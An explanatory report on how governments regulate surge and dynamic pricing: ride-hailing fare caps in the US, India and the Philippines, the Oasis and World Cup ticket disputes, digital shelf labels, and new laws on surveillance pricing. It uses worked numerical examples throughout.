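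The phrase "unconscionably excessive" does not set a numerical limit. Courts can compare the price with what the seller charged just before the disruption, and surge fares are designed to be much higher than that earlier price.

After critics accused Uber of gouging during Hurricane Sandy, the company reached an agreement with New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, on 8 July 2014 (Snyder, *Emergency in New York*, 2014). During a disruption, Uber would keep its fares within the range of the previous 60 days, excluding the three highest prices (Washington Examiner, *NY reaches price limit deal with car service Uber*). It could still charge surge fares on New Year's Eve and other busy nights. The agreement was to last three years (Fox Business, *Car Service Uber, New York AG Reach Deal on Emergency Pricing*), though the state's gouging law has no end date. Uber also announced a similar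 policy for the whole country.

Washington, D.C., uses nearly the same formula in its law, the Code of the District of Columbia's *§ 50–301.31. Dispatch services*. Suppose a company's four highest multipliers on separate days in the 60 days before the mayor declares an emergency were 3.4, 3.1, 2.6 and 2.2. The top three are excluded, so the company may charge up to 2.2 times the base fare. The cap therefore depends on recent demand, and would be lower for a hurricane after two quiet months than for one after a run of concerts and football finals, even though people need to get home just as badly.

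Nevada's rule is stricter and simpler. In an emergency, a ride-hailing company may not charge more than the base rate it had on file with the regulator on the day the emergency began. The company therefore can't raise the limit by filing a higher base rate after that day. The rule, in the Nevada Administrative Code's *Notification of base rates; prohibition against excessive fares during emergency*, took effect in September 2015.

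The rule is still in use. In August 2026, during wildfires in Washoe County, the regulator reminded companies that they could not charge surge prices there and asked passengers to send it details of suspect fares (Nevada Transportation Authority's *Rideshare Surge Pricing Prohibited During Governor’s Declared State of Emergency* (2026)).

### What happened when Nevada lifted its ban

Nevada bans surge pricing during declared emergencies, a rule that suits short emergencies. Governor Steve Sisolak declared an emergency in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and surge pricing stayed illegal for more than a year. Uber said the ban had reduced drivers' earnings and caused a driver shortage, and it urged its users to put pressure on Sisolak, according to Audacy's *Sisolak lifts ban on ride-share surge pricing*. Sisolak lifted the ban in 2021. His office said the rule was meant for "short emergencies"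 and that waits should fall (Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Regulation change should ease Uber, Lyft wait times*).

The best field evidence so far on the effects of a cap comes from the end of Nevada's ban. Bibler and Tremblay (2026), in *Price Caps on Platforms using Dynamic Pricing*, compared ride receipts from Nevada and other states before and after the ban ended. Prices in Nevada rose by 11–17% and stayed higher, and the number of rides rose by 13–16%.

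A price cap doesn't have to reduce sales. If the single owner of both kettle shops can't charge more than £40, the owner sells 60 kettles instead of 40, because each one still earns £20. A cap on fares can work the same way if the company was holding fares up to increase its own margin. But the cap also reduces what drivers receive, so some of them stay at home. Bibler and Tremblay show that a cap does harm if it lowers both the price and the number of rides, and they find that Nevada's cap lowered both.

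They estimate a supply elasticity between 0.84 and 1.12 and a demand elasticity above 2.3. If these figures held in the taxi example, with a supply elasticity of 1, the market would clear at only 1.23 times the normal fare, with 740 rides. Banning surges would mean 140 fewer rides, and a cap of 1.5 times the normal fare would have no effect.

Riders in Nevada seem far more sensitive to price than riders in Houston, where Castillo estimated elasticities of 0.18 and 0.63. Visitors to Las Vegas can easily take a taxi instead, which might explain some of the difference, but the gap is too large to treat any of these figures as settled.

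Bibler and Tremblay estimate the gain from lifting the price cap at up to $145,000–180,000 a day, or 12–19%. They also simulated limiting the company's commission to 15% while leaving the fare free, which would have produced a gain of 31% over the price cap. The driver would get at least $17 of a $20 fare, so this rule reduces the company's margin without losing drivers. Their model is simple, though, and a company that can keep only $3 might start charging a separate fee.

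The pandemic is the main threat to the study. Returning tourists would also raise prices and rides together, so the result depends on how well the other states show what would have happened anyway. In *Price Caps on Platforms using Dynamic Pricing*, a set of comments on the study, Carballa-Smichowski (2026) praises how it handles Covid restrictions but asks for more checks. Carballa-Smichowski also notes that the model leaves out waiting time and that the study should define whose welfare it measures. If waits became shorter, riders gained more than the estimate shows.

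In an opinion piece for The Nevada Independent, Waugh wrote that Las Vegas passengers were still waiting 45 minutes to an hour for a $50 ride of five miles, and called for a "reasonable cap" instead of a return to the ban. One writer's impression can't outweigh the receipts, but the two are compatible, because a shortage can shrink by a sixth and still leave passengers with long waits.

### A threat in Delhi and a veto in Honolulu

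In April 2016 the Delhi government tried to reduce pollution with an "odd-even" scheme, which limited the days people could drive according to their number plates. Demand for taxis rose, and so did fares. The chief minister, Arvind Kejriwal, threatened to cancel permits and impound cars that charged more than the official rates. Uber and Ola suspended surge pricing on 18 April, and Uber said its suspension was temporary and a response to the threat (Fortune's *Uber, Ola Temporarily Drop Surge Pricing in New Delhi* (2016)).

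The government had increased demand for taxis and then removed the higher fares that usually bring out more drivers. This situation corresponds to the top row of the table in the taxi example, where half of the people who want a car don't get one. But many of these riders weren't allowed to drive their own cars, so they had unusually little choice.

In June 2018, Honolulu's council voted 6–3 for a permanent cap on surge fares, to be set by the city, but the mayor vetoed the bill. Taxi companies, which already had price caps, supported it, and Uber and Lyft claimed that it would make Honolulu the first American city with such a rule (Civil Beat's *Caldwell vetoes bill to cap Uber and Lyft prices* (2018)). Council member Kymberly Pine, who supported the bill, was mainly worried about passengers, especially military personnel, who had paid exorbitant fares during surges.

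Mayor Kirk Caldwell vetoed the bill that month and told the city's lawyers to draft one allowing flexible fares if companies disclosed them (*Honolulu mayor vetoes bill to limit Uber, Lyft 'surge' fares* (2018)). Pine objected that this would let taxis surge too. The council had until 19 July to override the veto, which required six votes (Fry (2018), *Honolulu, Hawaii Ridesharing Price Control Ordinance Vetoed*). But two of the six members who had voted for the bill did so "with reservations", and one of them, Ikaika Anderson, told the Honolulu Star-Advertiser that nobody had contacted him about an override. The veto seems to have stood.

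### India's moving cap

India has changed its national limit several times. Guidelines from December 2016 let companies charge up to three times the base fare by day and four times between midnight and 5 a.m., but they applied only to small "economy" taxis. Guidelines from 2020 lowered the limit to 1.5 times the base fare. On 1 July 2025 the transport ministry raised it to twice the base fare and set a minimum fare of half the base fare, as Gandhi reports in *Govt permits surge fares of up to 2x base rate*.

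State governments license the companies and set the base fare. The ministry gave the states three months to adopt the new guidelines. A company that breaks the pricing rules can lose its licence, according to Kashmir Life's *Govt Limits Surge Pricing for App Cabs*. Drivers with their own cars must receive at least 80% of the fare, and the ministry says this will bring more of them out during surges.

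The strictness of a cap depends on both the multiple and the base fare, which states set. A limit of 1.5 times a base fare of ₹200 allows the same ₹300 fare as a limit of 2 times a base fare of ₹150. State control of the base fare also prevents a company from responding to a cap by raising its normal fare, as Castillo and colleagues expected companies to do if surges were banned.

Maharashtra, the state that includes Mumbai, chose a lower cap. On 16 September 2025 the Mumbai transport office limited surge fares to 1.5 times the base fare and gave Uber, Ola and Rapido two days to change their algorithms. An official said commuters had reported paying up to three times the standard rate (Free Press Journal's *Relief For Commuters* (2025)). The order also limited off-peak discounts to 25% to prevent fare wars.

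The limit on discounts could prevent more rides than the cap. Suppose a quiet hour has 300 requests and 600 drivers at the normal fare. With the same elasticities as before, the market clears at 0.63 times the normal fare, with 476 rides. If the fare can't go below 0.75 times the normal fare, only 400 people travel and 120 drivers sit idle. The limit therefore prevents 76 rides, while the cap of 1.5 prevented 21 in the busy hour. The national minimum of 0.5 would have had no effect here.

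In July 2026 Maharashtra issued its full aggregator policy, which requires every company to have a licence, regulates surges and discounts, and caps convenience fees (Pathak, 2026, *Maharashtra Rolls Out New Aggregator Policy*).

Karnataka, whose capital is Bengaluru, has gone further than either. It introduced a cap in April 2016, and later limited surges to twice the base fare. In February 2024 the state ordered that flexible fares be replaced with fixed ones that depend on the price of the car. For the cheapest class, riders would pay ₹100 for the first four kilometres and ₹24 for each one after that, so a ten-kilometre trip would cost ₹244 at any hour. The order had not yet taken effect when LocalCircles (2024), an Indian survey company, described it later that year.

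### What Uber says about Bengaluru

Uber has used Bengaluru as its main example in arguing against caps. It claimed that the cap of 2 made drivers there earn 8–15% less on average than drivers in Hyderabad, and take home 22–25% less after accounting for Bengaluru's higher costs, according to the Indian news site Inc42. It also said that two in five riders cancelled because of long waits, and that only one trip in five had a surge fare (Deccan Herald's *Cap on fares lowering drivers' earnings*).

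Uber made these claims while the national government was considering a cap of 3. The two cities also differ in traffic, costs and the number of drivers, so a gap in earnings doesn't show the cap's effect.

The figures are also hard to reconcile. Five trips with a normal fare of ₹100, one of them surging to the full cap of ₹200, bring in ₹600. If the cap cut this revenue by 8%, the surging trip would have cost about ₹252 without it, and if by 15%, about ₹306. So even if every surge in Bengaluru reached the cap, the average surge without it would have to be between 2.5 and 3 times the normal fare. Lost trips could explain part of the difference, if the cap really caused the cancellations. An independent comparison of Bengaluru before and after the cap would be much more useful than a comparison with Hyderabad.

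Public First's industry report *Uber Ridesharing in Review* likewise says that rigid caps and bans lead to longer waits and fewer completed trips. The taxi example and the Nevada study point in the same direction, but neither supports driver losses as large as those Uber attributes to a cap of 2.

### A Christmas cap in the Philippines

Since 2019, the Philippines has limited surges to twice the base fare, but the rule didn't explain how to calculate the surge, and passengers often complained (SunStar's *LTFRB issues temporary cut in TNVS surge pricing*). On 12 December 2025 the transport regulator, the LTFRB, ordered a lower and more exact limit for the holidays, under which the surge could not exceed the distance and time charges combined. It moved the start from 17 to 20 December because the companies, particularly Grab, asked for more time to change their systems (Manila Bulletin's *Surge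 pricing cap implementation for TNVS moved to Dec 20* (2025)). The old rules were to return after 4 January 2026, according to Inquirer's *LTFRB issues circular imposing cut, changes in surge pricing for TNVS* (2025).

*Important Notice on Temporary Surge Pricing Cap* (Martin, 2025) gives users of the app Xpress an example in which the distance costs ₱75 and the time ₱20, so the surge can add at most ₱95. The limit leaves out the flag-down fare, the fixed amount at the start of each trip, so it is proportionally tighter for short trips. With a flag-down fare of ₱45, the fare for this trip could rise from ₱140 to ₱235, or 1.68 times normal, while a longer trip with ₱300 for distance and time could rise to 1.87 times normal. Drivers who can choose would therefore have a reason to prefer long trips.

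The order also barred companies from taking any commission on the surge. If a company normally keeps 20%, a driver earns as much from a ₱95 surge without commission as from a ₱119 surge with it. The ban offsets part of the cap's effect on drivers' earnings, and it is close to the commission limit that did best in Bibler and Tremblay's simulation.

A drivers' group said the cap threatened their earnings at a time of expensive fuel and heavy traffic (BusinessWorld's *TNVS community raises alarm over LTFRB’s holiday surge pricing cap* (2025)), and some drivers threatened a boycott. Grab warned that the policy could shift the burden from riders to drivers. These predictions would be hard to test because the cap lasted 16 days, over a holiday when traffic and demand are unusual.

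### Fees that get round a cap

A company can get around a fare cap by adding a separate fee. Suppose a trip normally costs ₹200 and the cap is 1.5 times that. The company charges ₹300 plus a ₹17 "convenience fee", which brings the total to about 1.59 times the normal fare, the market-clearing level. Requests fall to 756, but if the company keeps the fee, only 735 drivers come out. Riders pay almost exactly what they would have paid without the cap, and 21 of them don't get a car.

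Regulators have learned to expect companies to get round fare caps by charging other fees. The Philippine order threatened penalties for companies that used indirect fees in this way (Salcedo, *LTFRB imposes 19-day cap on TNVS surge pricing*, 2025). In July 2026 the same regulator moved to limit booking fees on taxi apps to ₱60 (DWIZ, *P60 price cap sa booking fees ng app-based taxi*, 2026). Maharashtra's cap on convenience fees and India's action against advance "tips" on Rapido and Ola serve the same purpose.

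Companies may also simply ignore the limits. In the LocalCircles survey *79% app taxi users say “Driver Cancelling Ride” after finding destination* (2022), 45% of app taxi users said they had paid surges of more than 1.5 times the base fare, the limit in the national guidelines at the time, and 71% said that drivers still cancelled rides. People with complaints may be more likely to answer such surveys, and some respondents may have lived in states that hadn't adopted the guidelines. Few riders know the exact base fare, so they may also have misjudged the multiple.

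The same problem makes caps hard to enforce. When Uber showed riders a multiplier, such as 1.8, they could report one that exceeded the cap. Under upfront pricing, riders see only the total, so an inspector has to work out the normal fare for that trip to tell whether the company broke the rule. The Philippine regulator dealt with this by requiring companies to submit their old and new fare algorithms, with screenshots, by 17 December. Companies that didn't comply could not charge any surge (Daily Tribune (2025)).

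### The case for a cap

In a hurricane, few extra drivers may come out at any price, because the roads are flooded and they have families to look after. As in the example with no response from drivers, a high fare then brings no more cars, and a cap leaves money with people who are trying to reach safety. Uber's Travis Kalanick defended the New York agreement as a balance between the availability of transport and "community expectations of affordability during disasters". In a wildfire, however, the drivers who could help may be an hour away and need extra pay to come, but Nevada's rule allows only the normal fare. The formula used in New York and Washington, D.C., still allows some surge pricing.

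Pine wanted to protect riders who have no alternative to a car even in normal times. A company with few rivals can charge these captive riders well above the fare that clears the market, and a cap limits how much it can charge. But captive riders also make the shortage under a cap worse, because they keep asking for a car when the fare rises. If the demand elasticity in the taxi example is 0.5 instead of 1, a cap of 1.5 leaves about 245 people waiting instead of 65.

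A third reason to cap fares is trust, though a cap helps only partly. India's competition authority found that 68% of drivers believed riders paid a different surge from the one drivers were offered, according to BQ Prime's *Cab aggregators should make surge pricing transparent, says CCI*. If riders know that the fare can never exceed twice the normal one, they can at least plan for it. But a cap doesn't show how the company sets the fare below that limit or how it divides the money. The authority asked the companies for more transparency, which Mayor Caldwell also favored in Honolulu.

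According to Dil (2026), in *As D.C. weighs rideshare reform, Uber warns of higher fares*, a bill now before the council in Washington, D.C., would prevent "surveillance-based fare discrimination" (fares based on personal data), require more insurance and shorten waits for wheelchair-accessible cars. The reported provisions don't include a new cap on surge fares.

Uber claims that the bill would raise fares by 10% in the first year, because of the insurance and because thousands of drivers would leave, which would cause more surges. Losing drivers does raise surge prices. If a tenth of the 600 drivers in the taxi example quit, the market-clearing multiplier rises from 1.59 to 1.70. But Uber's forecast relies on its own data from other states with strict rules for new drivers. Brianne K. Nadeau, the council member who wrote the bill, accused the company of "fear mongering" in *Nadeau pushes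 back against ride fare scare tactics* (2026). Two disability rights groups announced on 4 December that the bill had passed its first vote (AAPD (2026)). It needs a second before it can go to the mayor.

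## What rules govern changing prices for tickets and groceries?

Concert promoters and supermarkets choose their own prices, so most of the rules for them concern what they must tell customers about price changes and which data they may use. By contrast, a regulator that caps taxi fares usually knows the normal fare and often sets it.

### A queue for Oasis

Tickets for reunion concerts by the rock band Oasis went on sale online on 31 August 2024. Many fans queued for hours expecting to pay about £150 to stand, then found that the remaining standing tickets cost about £355. On 5 September, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation into the seller, Ticketmaster, partly to find out whether it had warned buyers about dynamic pricing (CMA, *Ticketmaster*, 2024).

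The standing tickets came in two batches at different prices, and the more expensive batch went on sale as soon as the cheaper one sold out. Many people assumed that software had raised the price as the queue grew, but Cardell (2025), the CMA's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee a year later that the authority had found no evidence of this.

The CMA objected to what Ticketmaster had told its customers. Fans in the queue didn't know there were two prices, or that the price would jump. Ticketmaster also sold some seats as "platinum" for almost 2.5 times the standard price without properly explaining that they were no better than some standard seats in the same areas. It sold more than 900,000 tickets in all, according to ICPEN's *CMA seeks changes to the way Ticketmaster labels tickets*.

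Ticketmaster's *Undertakings to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA)*, signed in September 2025, require it to announce 24 hours before a sale if identical tickets will have different prices, and to explain that the expensive ones go on sale once the cheap ones run out. People in an online queue must see the lowest and highest prices on sale. Ticketmaster has to update this range within 30 minutes of the start and then at least every 15 minutes. It may not imply that one ticket is better than another when it isn't, and it must report to the CMA every six months for two years.

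These rules would have helped the Oasis fans, but Ticketmaster still doesn't have to disclose how many tickets remain at each price. Suppose a concert has 4,000 standing tickets at £150 and 6,000 at £355, and the site sells 200 a minute, cheapest first. The £150 tickets are gone after 20 minutes, ten minutes before the first compulsory update. Ticketmaster has also promised to update as often as is reasonably practicable, so it should update sooner than that. Even so, a fan with 30,000 people ahead in the queue may see a range of £150 to £355 and have no real chance of paying £150.

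Ticketmaster admitted no breach of the law and paid no fine or refunds. The consumer group Which? said in *Oasis tickets* (2024) that it was disappointed the CMA had not demanded refunds for fans who paid more than the expected price. In the example above, refunds would have come to £205 each for 6,000 people, or £1.23 million for a single night. Because the sale took place in 2024, the CMA had to use its old powers, under which it had to get Ticketmaster's agreement or go to court. For conduct since April 2025, it can decide by itself that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

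### Britain's advice to sellers

While the case was open, the CMA also reviewed dynamic pricing across the economy. The CMA's *dynamic pricing* (2025) found that British consumer law does not prohibit the practice. The law does prohibit misleading customers or leaving out information they need to make a decision. Depending on the case, that information may include that prices can change, why they change, and the lowest and highest prices a customer might face.

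The accompanying *Tips for businesses using dynamic pricing* (2025) advises companies not to rush customers whose price might change while they queue, and not to change the price while a customer is paying. It also advises them to explain words such as "reserved", which a customer may take to mean that the price is fixed.

The CMA expects dynamic pricing to help customers most when they can switch to a cheaper time, when sellers compete, or when a higher price brings out more supply, as it may with taxis. None of these conditions holds for a one-off concert. Suppose a hall has 10,000 seats, and 30,000 − 100 × P people would buy one at £P. At £100, 20,000 people want a seat and half of them get one. At £200, 10,000 want one. The higher price doubles revenue from £1 million to £2 million without adding a seat. Surge pricing for taxis likewise raises revenue without adding supply when no extra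 drivers respond.

The usual defence of the higher price is that resellers will charge it anyway. If the promoter sells at £100, resellers can buy seats and sell them for up to £200. The promoter and the band then lose money to people who contributed nothing to the concert. This argument is strong where resale is easy, but weak if the seller can tie each ticket to a name.

### The World Cup

Fifa, football's world governing body, made that argument in 2026. Its president, Gianni Infantino, said it "had to apply market rates" because fans in North America would have faced high resale prices anyway, according to City AM's *Fifa defends World Cup ticket prices*.

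OPB's *FIFA's World Cup ticket sales outraged fans. Now they are under investigation* (2026) describes this World Cup as the first with dynamic pricing. FIFA rejected the term. It said that it used "variable pricing", reviewing demand and adjusting prices between sales phases, and that no price changed automatically. The CMA's definition of dynamic pricing also excludes the Oasis sale, because those prices didn't respond to demand. These distinctions matter legally, but buyers who waited paid more in both cases.

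Between October 2025 and April 2026, Fifa raised prices for more than 90 of the 104 matches, and prices in the three main categories rose by an average of 34%, according to press reports cited in the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James and Attorney General Davenport Subpoena FIFA* (2026). On 27 May the attorneys general of New York and New Jersey demanded documents from Fifa to find out whether its public statements and staged release of tickets had pushed prices up. They were also investigating complaints from earlier buyers, who reported getting worse seats than they expected. Fifa had sold tickets by zone, then separated the best seats in each zone and sold them at a higher price.

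EU competition law forbids a dominant company to abuse its position, even if it has made no agreement with a competitor. Football Supporters Europe and the consumer organisation Euroconsumers relied on this rule when they complained to the European Commission about Fifa on 24 March 2026. They argued that a seller with rivals could not have raised some prices by about 25% between sales phases, or charged at least $4,185 for a seat at the World Cup final when Fifa's original bid documents had projected $1,550 for a top-category seat. They asked the Commission to stop the price changes and cap the remaining prices immediately. By May it had apparently taken no formal action, and Linklaters' *World Cup 2026 ticketing and EU competition law* (2026) judged it "virtually impossible" that the Commission would do so in time. The timeline in Euroconsumers' *FIFA* (2026) still ends with the complaint.

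The complainants point out that Fifa charged both the buyer and the seller 15% on its own resale site, which weakens its defence. A ticket resold for $1,000 cost the buyer $1,150, brought the seller $850 and earned Fifa $300. These fees give Fifa less reason to stop resale, although it keeps more by charging the full price itself. Fifa says it spends 90% of its revenue on football around the world.

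High prices can also fail commercially. *FIFA’s foray into dynamic pricing may be backfiring* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported on 2 June, shortly before the tournament began, that some prices were falling as the backlash reduced demand.

### Information or a ban

Campaigners in Europe have asked for a ban on dynamic pricing at live events. Live DMA's *Joint Call to Ban Dynamic Pricing in Live Events* (2025) argues that dynamic pricing excludes fans who can't pay, and that for certain events the extra money goes to dominant ticket companies instead of artists, clubs or organisers. The European consumer group BEUC asks for less in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which recommends that sellers disclose dynamic pricing and never raise the price after a customer has selected a product.

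On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a regulation that would impose nearly twenty new duties on online sellers. Concertgoers would get more information about dynamic pricing while they queue online, according to The Irish Times' *Concertgoers to be given more information about dynamic pricing* (2026). Ticketmaster has already promised something similar in Britain. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the proposal, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

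Information helps a fan decide whether to join the queue, but it can't make a ticket cheaper. In the hall example, a perfectly informed crowd would still pay £200. A ban on changing prices wouldn't necessarily lower the price either, because a promoter who knew the demand could charge £200 from the start.

### Shelf labels and surge prices

Supermarkets have a different reason to change prices rarely, which is that someone has to replace the paper labels. Digital shelf labels, small screens that a shop can update from a computer, remove that work. Walmart announced in June 2024 that it would install them in 2,300 stores by 2026, and said that a price change that used to take a worker two days would take minutes. Two months later, US senators Elizabeth Warren and Bob Casey wrote to Kroger, worried that it could use such labels to raise prices when demand was high. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to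 bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, reports that Kroger uses digital labels to change prices quickly but says it does not base the changes on personal data.

The fear has some logic. If a worker paid £12 an hour needs a minute to change a paper label, raising a price for a hot afternoon and lowering it again costs 40p. Adding 10p to the price of an ice cream that sells 30 times that afternoon brings in up to £3, so a surge would be profitable even with paper labels. The same increase on a jar of mustard that sells twice would lose money. Digital labels remove the 40p labour cost and make surges possible on everything.

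Ioannis Stamatopoulos, Robert Sanders and Robert Bray, three American business school researchers, used prices from 2019 to 2024 to compare how often an unnamed grocery chain raised prices temporarily before and after it began installing digital labels in October 2022. Before the labels, 0.005% of products had a temporary price increase on any given day. Afterwards, the share rose by 0.0006 percentage points. In a shop with 30,000 products, that is an increase from 1.5 products a day to about 1.7, or one extra surge every five or six days. Discounts became slightly more common.

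Before the new labels, the chain hardly used surge pricing even on its best-selling products, where it should already have done so if paper labels had been the main obstacle. Shoppers who find that milk costs more at five o'clock can go to another shop, and may not come back. The retail analyst Neil Saunders says in Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026) that customers accept changing prices for flights and taxis because seats and cars are scarce, but groceries are plentiful.

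The study covers one chain, over a period when politicians were watching for this behaviour. It also can't detect surge pricing presented as a discount. A shop that charges £2.00 and adds 20p at busy times ends up with the same prices as one that charges £2.20 and takes 20p off at quiet times, but only the first shows up as a temporary increase.

Restaurants and pubs have found that it matters whether they present a price difference as a surcharge or a discount. In 2023 the British pub company Stonegate drew complaints when it began charging about 20p more for a pint at busy times in some 800 pubs, although pubs have offered happy-hour discounts for decades. In February 2024 the burger chain Wendy's said it would test dynamic pricing on new digital menu boards. After an outcry, it said it had no plans to raise prices at the busiest times and might use the boards to offer discounts at slower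 ones.

State legislators in Rhode Island, Maine and Arizona introduced bills in 2025 to restrict digital shelf labels, and the Arizona bill would have banned them. A ban is one of the few grocery proposals that would make it harder for stores to raise a price for all shoppers. It would also slow markdowns on food that is about to expire, and it would not affect online grocery prices, which don't depend on shelf labels.

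### Prices that depend on the buyer

Most of the new American laws deal with personalised pricing instead. New York State began by requiring disclosure. Since November 2025, businesses that set prices using an algorithm and a customer's personal data have had to display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The state can seek up to $1,000 for each violation. The law does not limit the price.

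The National Retail Federation, the main trade body for American retailers, challenged even this requirement in court on free speech grounds, arguing that the notice would make shoppers suspicious of algorithms that mostly give them discounts. Judge Jed Rakoff, who had earlier let the price-fixing claim against Uber's chief executive proceed, dismissed the case in October 2025 because the notice states a plain fact.

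The law arguably requires the notice on ordinary taxi surge fares, even when everyone on the same street corner pays the same. It treats any data that can be linked to a person or a phone as personal, including location. It exempts location only where a taxi app uses it to calculate a fare from the distance and duration of the trip, and a surge fare also depends on which area the rider is in. If the notice appears on ordinary surges, riders can learn little from it about whether the app is using other data about them.

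Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey have passed laws banning surveillance pricing, and Seattle followed in October 2026. The Maryland, New Jersey and Seattle measures concern groceries. EPIC, a privacy group that supports these laws, ties the practice to data about the individual buyer in *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, so a supermarket that charges everyone more for ice cream on a hot afternoon isn't practicing surveillance pricing.

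On 12 November 2026, the New York City Council voted 44 to 5 for a bill that covers far more than groceries. According to EPIC, the bill bans businesses from using software to charge customers different prices based on their personal data. The city could fine a business up to $1,000 for each violation. Mayor Zohran Mamdani welcomed the vote but had not signed the bill by 17 November. Under the city's charter, it becomes law after 30 days if he neither signs nor vetoes it.

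The two New York texts treat the same practices quite differently:

| Practice | State disclosure law | City bill |
|---|---|---|
| Ice cream costs everyone more on a hot afternoon | No notice | Allowed |
| A fare is higher because the rider's phone battery is low | Notice | Banned |
| Grocery delivery costs more at addresses with few shops nearby | Probably needs a notice | Allowed if tied to local supply and demand |
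| A shopper gets a discount chosen from past purchases | Notice | Allowed if the discount is genuine and transparent |
| A website tests random prices on different shoppers | No notice | Allowed |

The battery example comes from the city council, which cited a whistleblower at a large ride-hailing company. In 2016 Keith Chen, then Uber's head of economic research, said people with low batteries were more willing to accept surge prices, but that Uber did not use this to set fares. Smalley notes that there is little public evidence so far of how common such practices are, and Saunders doubts they are widespread among mainstream retailers.

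A law that applies only where personal data sets the price would not cover random price tests, such as those on the delivery app Instacart. In 2025 the consumer organisation Consumer Reports had volunteers look up the same groceries on the app at the same time, and found differences of up to 23% for a single item. Shoppers were paying different prices for the same thing, which is what people dislike about surveillance pricing, but Instacart said the tests did not use personal data. It ended them that December.

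### Discounts for some

Consumer groups argue that shops used to set prices without knowing who their shoppers were, and that a company that knows which shoppers are desperate can take advantage of them. Consumer Reports' *New York City expected to become the second city in the nation* welcomes the city bill but objects to its exceptions for location and purchase history. It gives the example of a shop that discounts nappies, except for a parent who orders baby products in the middle of the night, because that parent has no time to compare prices.

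Retailers reply that they mostly use personal data to offer discounts, and the city bill protects loyalty schemes and reduced prices for students and veterans. BEUC would allow prices based on a customer's profile only if they are discounts. But a seller sets the price from which it deducts the discount, so it could raise that price first.

With a single price, the owner of both kettle shops earns most by charging £60, which sells 40 kettles and makes a profit of £1,600. If the owner can tell which households would pay more than others, the most profitable prices are about £73 and £47. The shops then charge 27 households £73 and advertise a £26 discount to 26 others, raising profit to about £2,130.

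Of the households with a discount, 13 would have bought at £60 and now save £13, and another 13 could not afford a kettle before. The 27 households without a discount pay £13 more than before, even though the shops have only offered discounts. A rule that permits discounts and bans surcharges would allow all of this. If the rule banned both, the 27 would be protected but the other 26 would lose their cheaper kettles, and it is hard to say in general which group is poorer.

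### Who will check?

The city's fine is large compared with what a company could gain from a single sale. If an app added $3 to the fare of each rider with a low battery, fines of $1,000 would exceed the gain if the city proved one case in 300. But customers see only their own price and can't easily tell whether others are offered a lower one, so the city would need the company's records to prove a case.

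Consumer Reports warns that a state law could also override the city's. New York's legislature passed its own bill against personalised pricing, the One Fair Price Act, in June 2026, but Governor Kathy Hochul had still not signed it in mid-November. Smalley reports that advocates fear she will weaken it, since New York governors can negotiate changes to a bill as a condition of signing.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a draft policy statement on personalised pricing in August 2026. Such statements explain how the agency interprets existing law and create no new offences. Californian prosecutors have already used existing law against personalised pricing. Target, a retail chain, paid $5 million in 2022 to settle their claims that its app showed lower prices to customers in the car park than to those inside the shop.

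In October the FTC also ordered nine companies, including Uber, DoorDash, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to charge some customers more and to pay some workers less. The companies' answers could show how often personal data changes a price, which tests with volunteers can't show. They could also show whether Uber uses such data when it calculates a driver's pay separately from the rider's fare.
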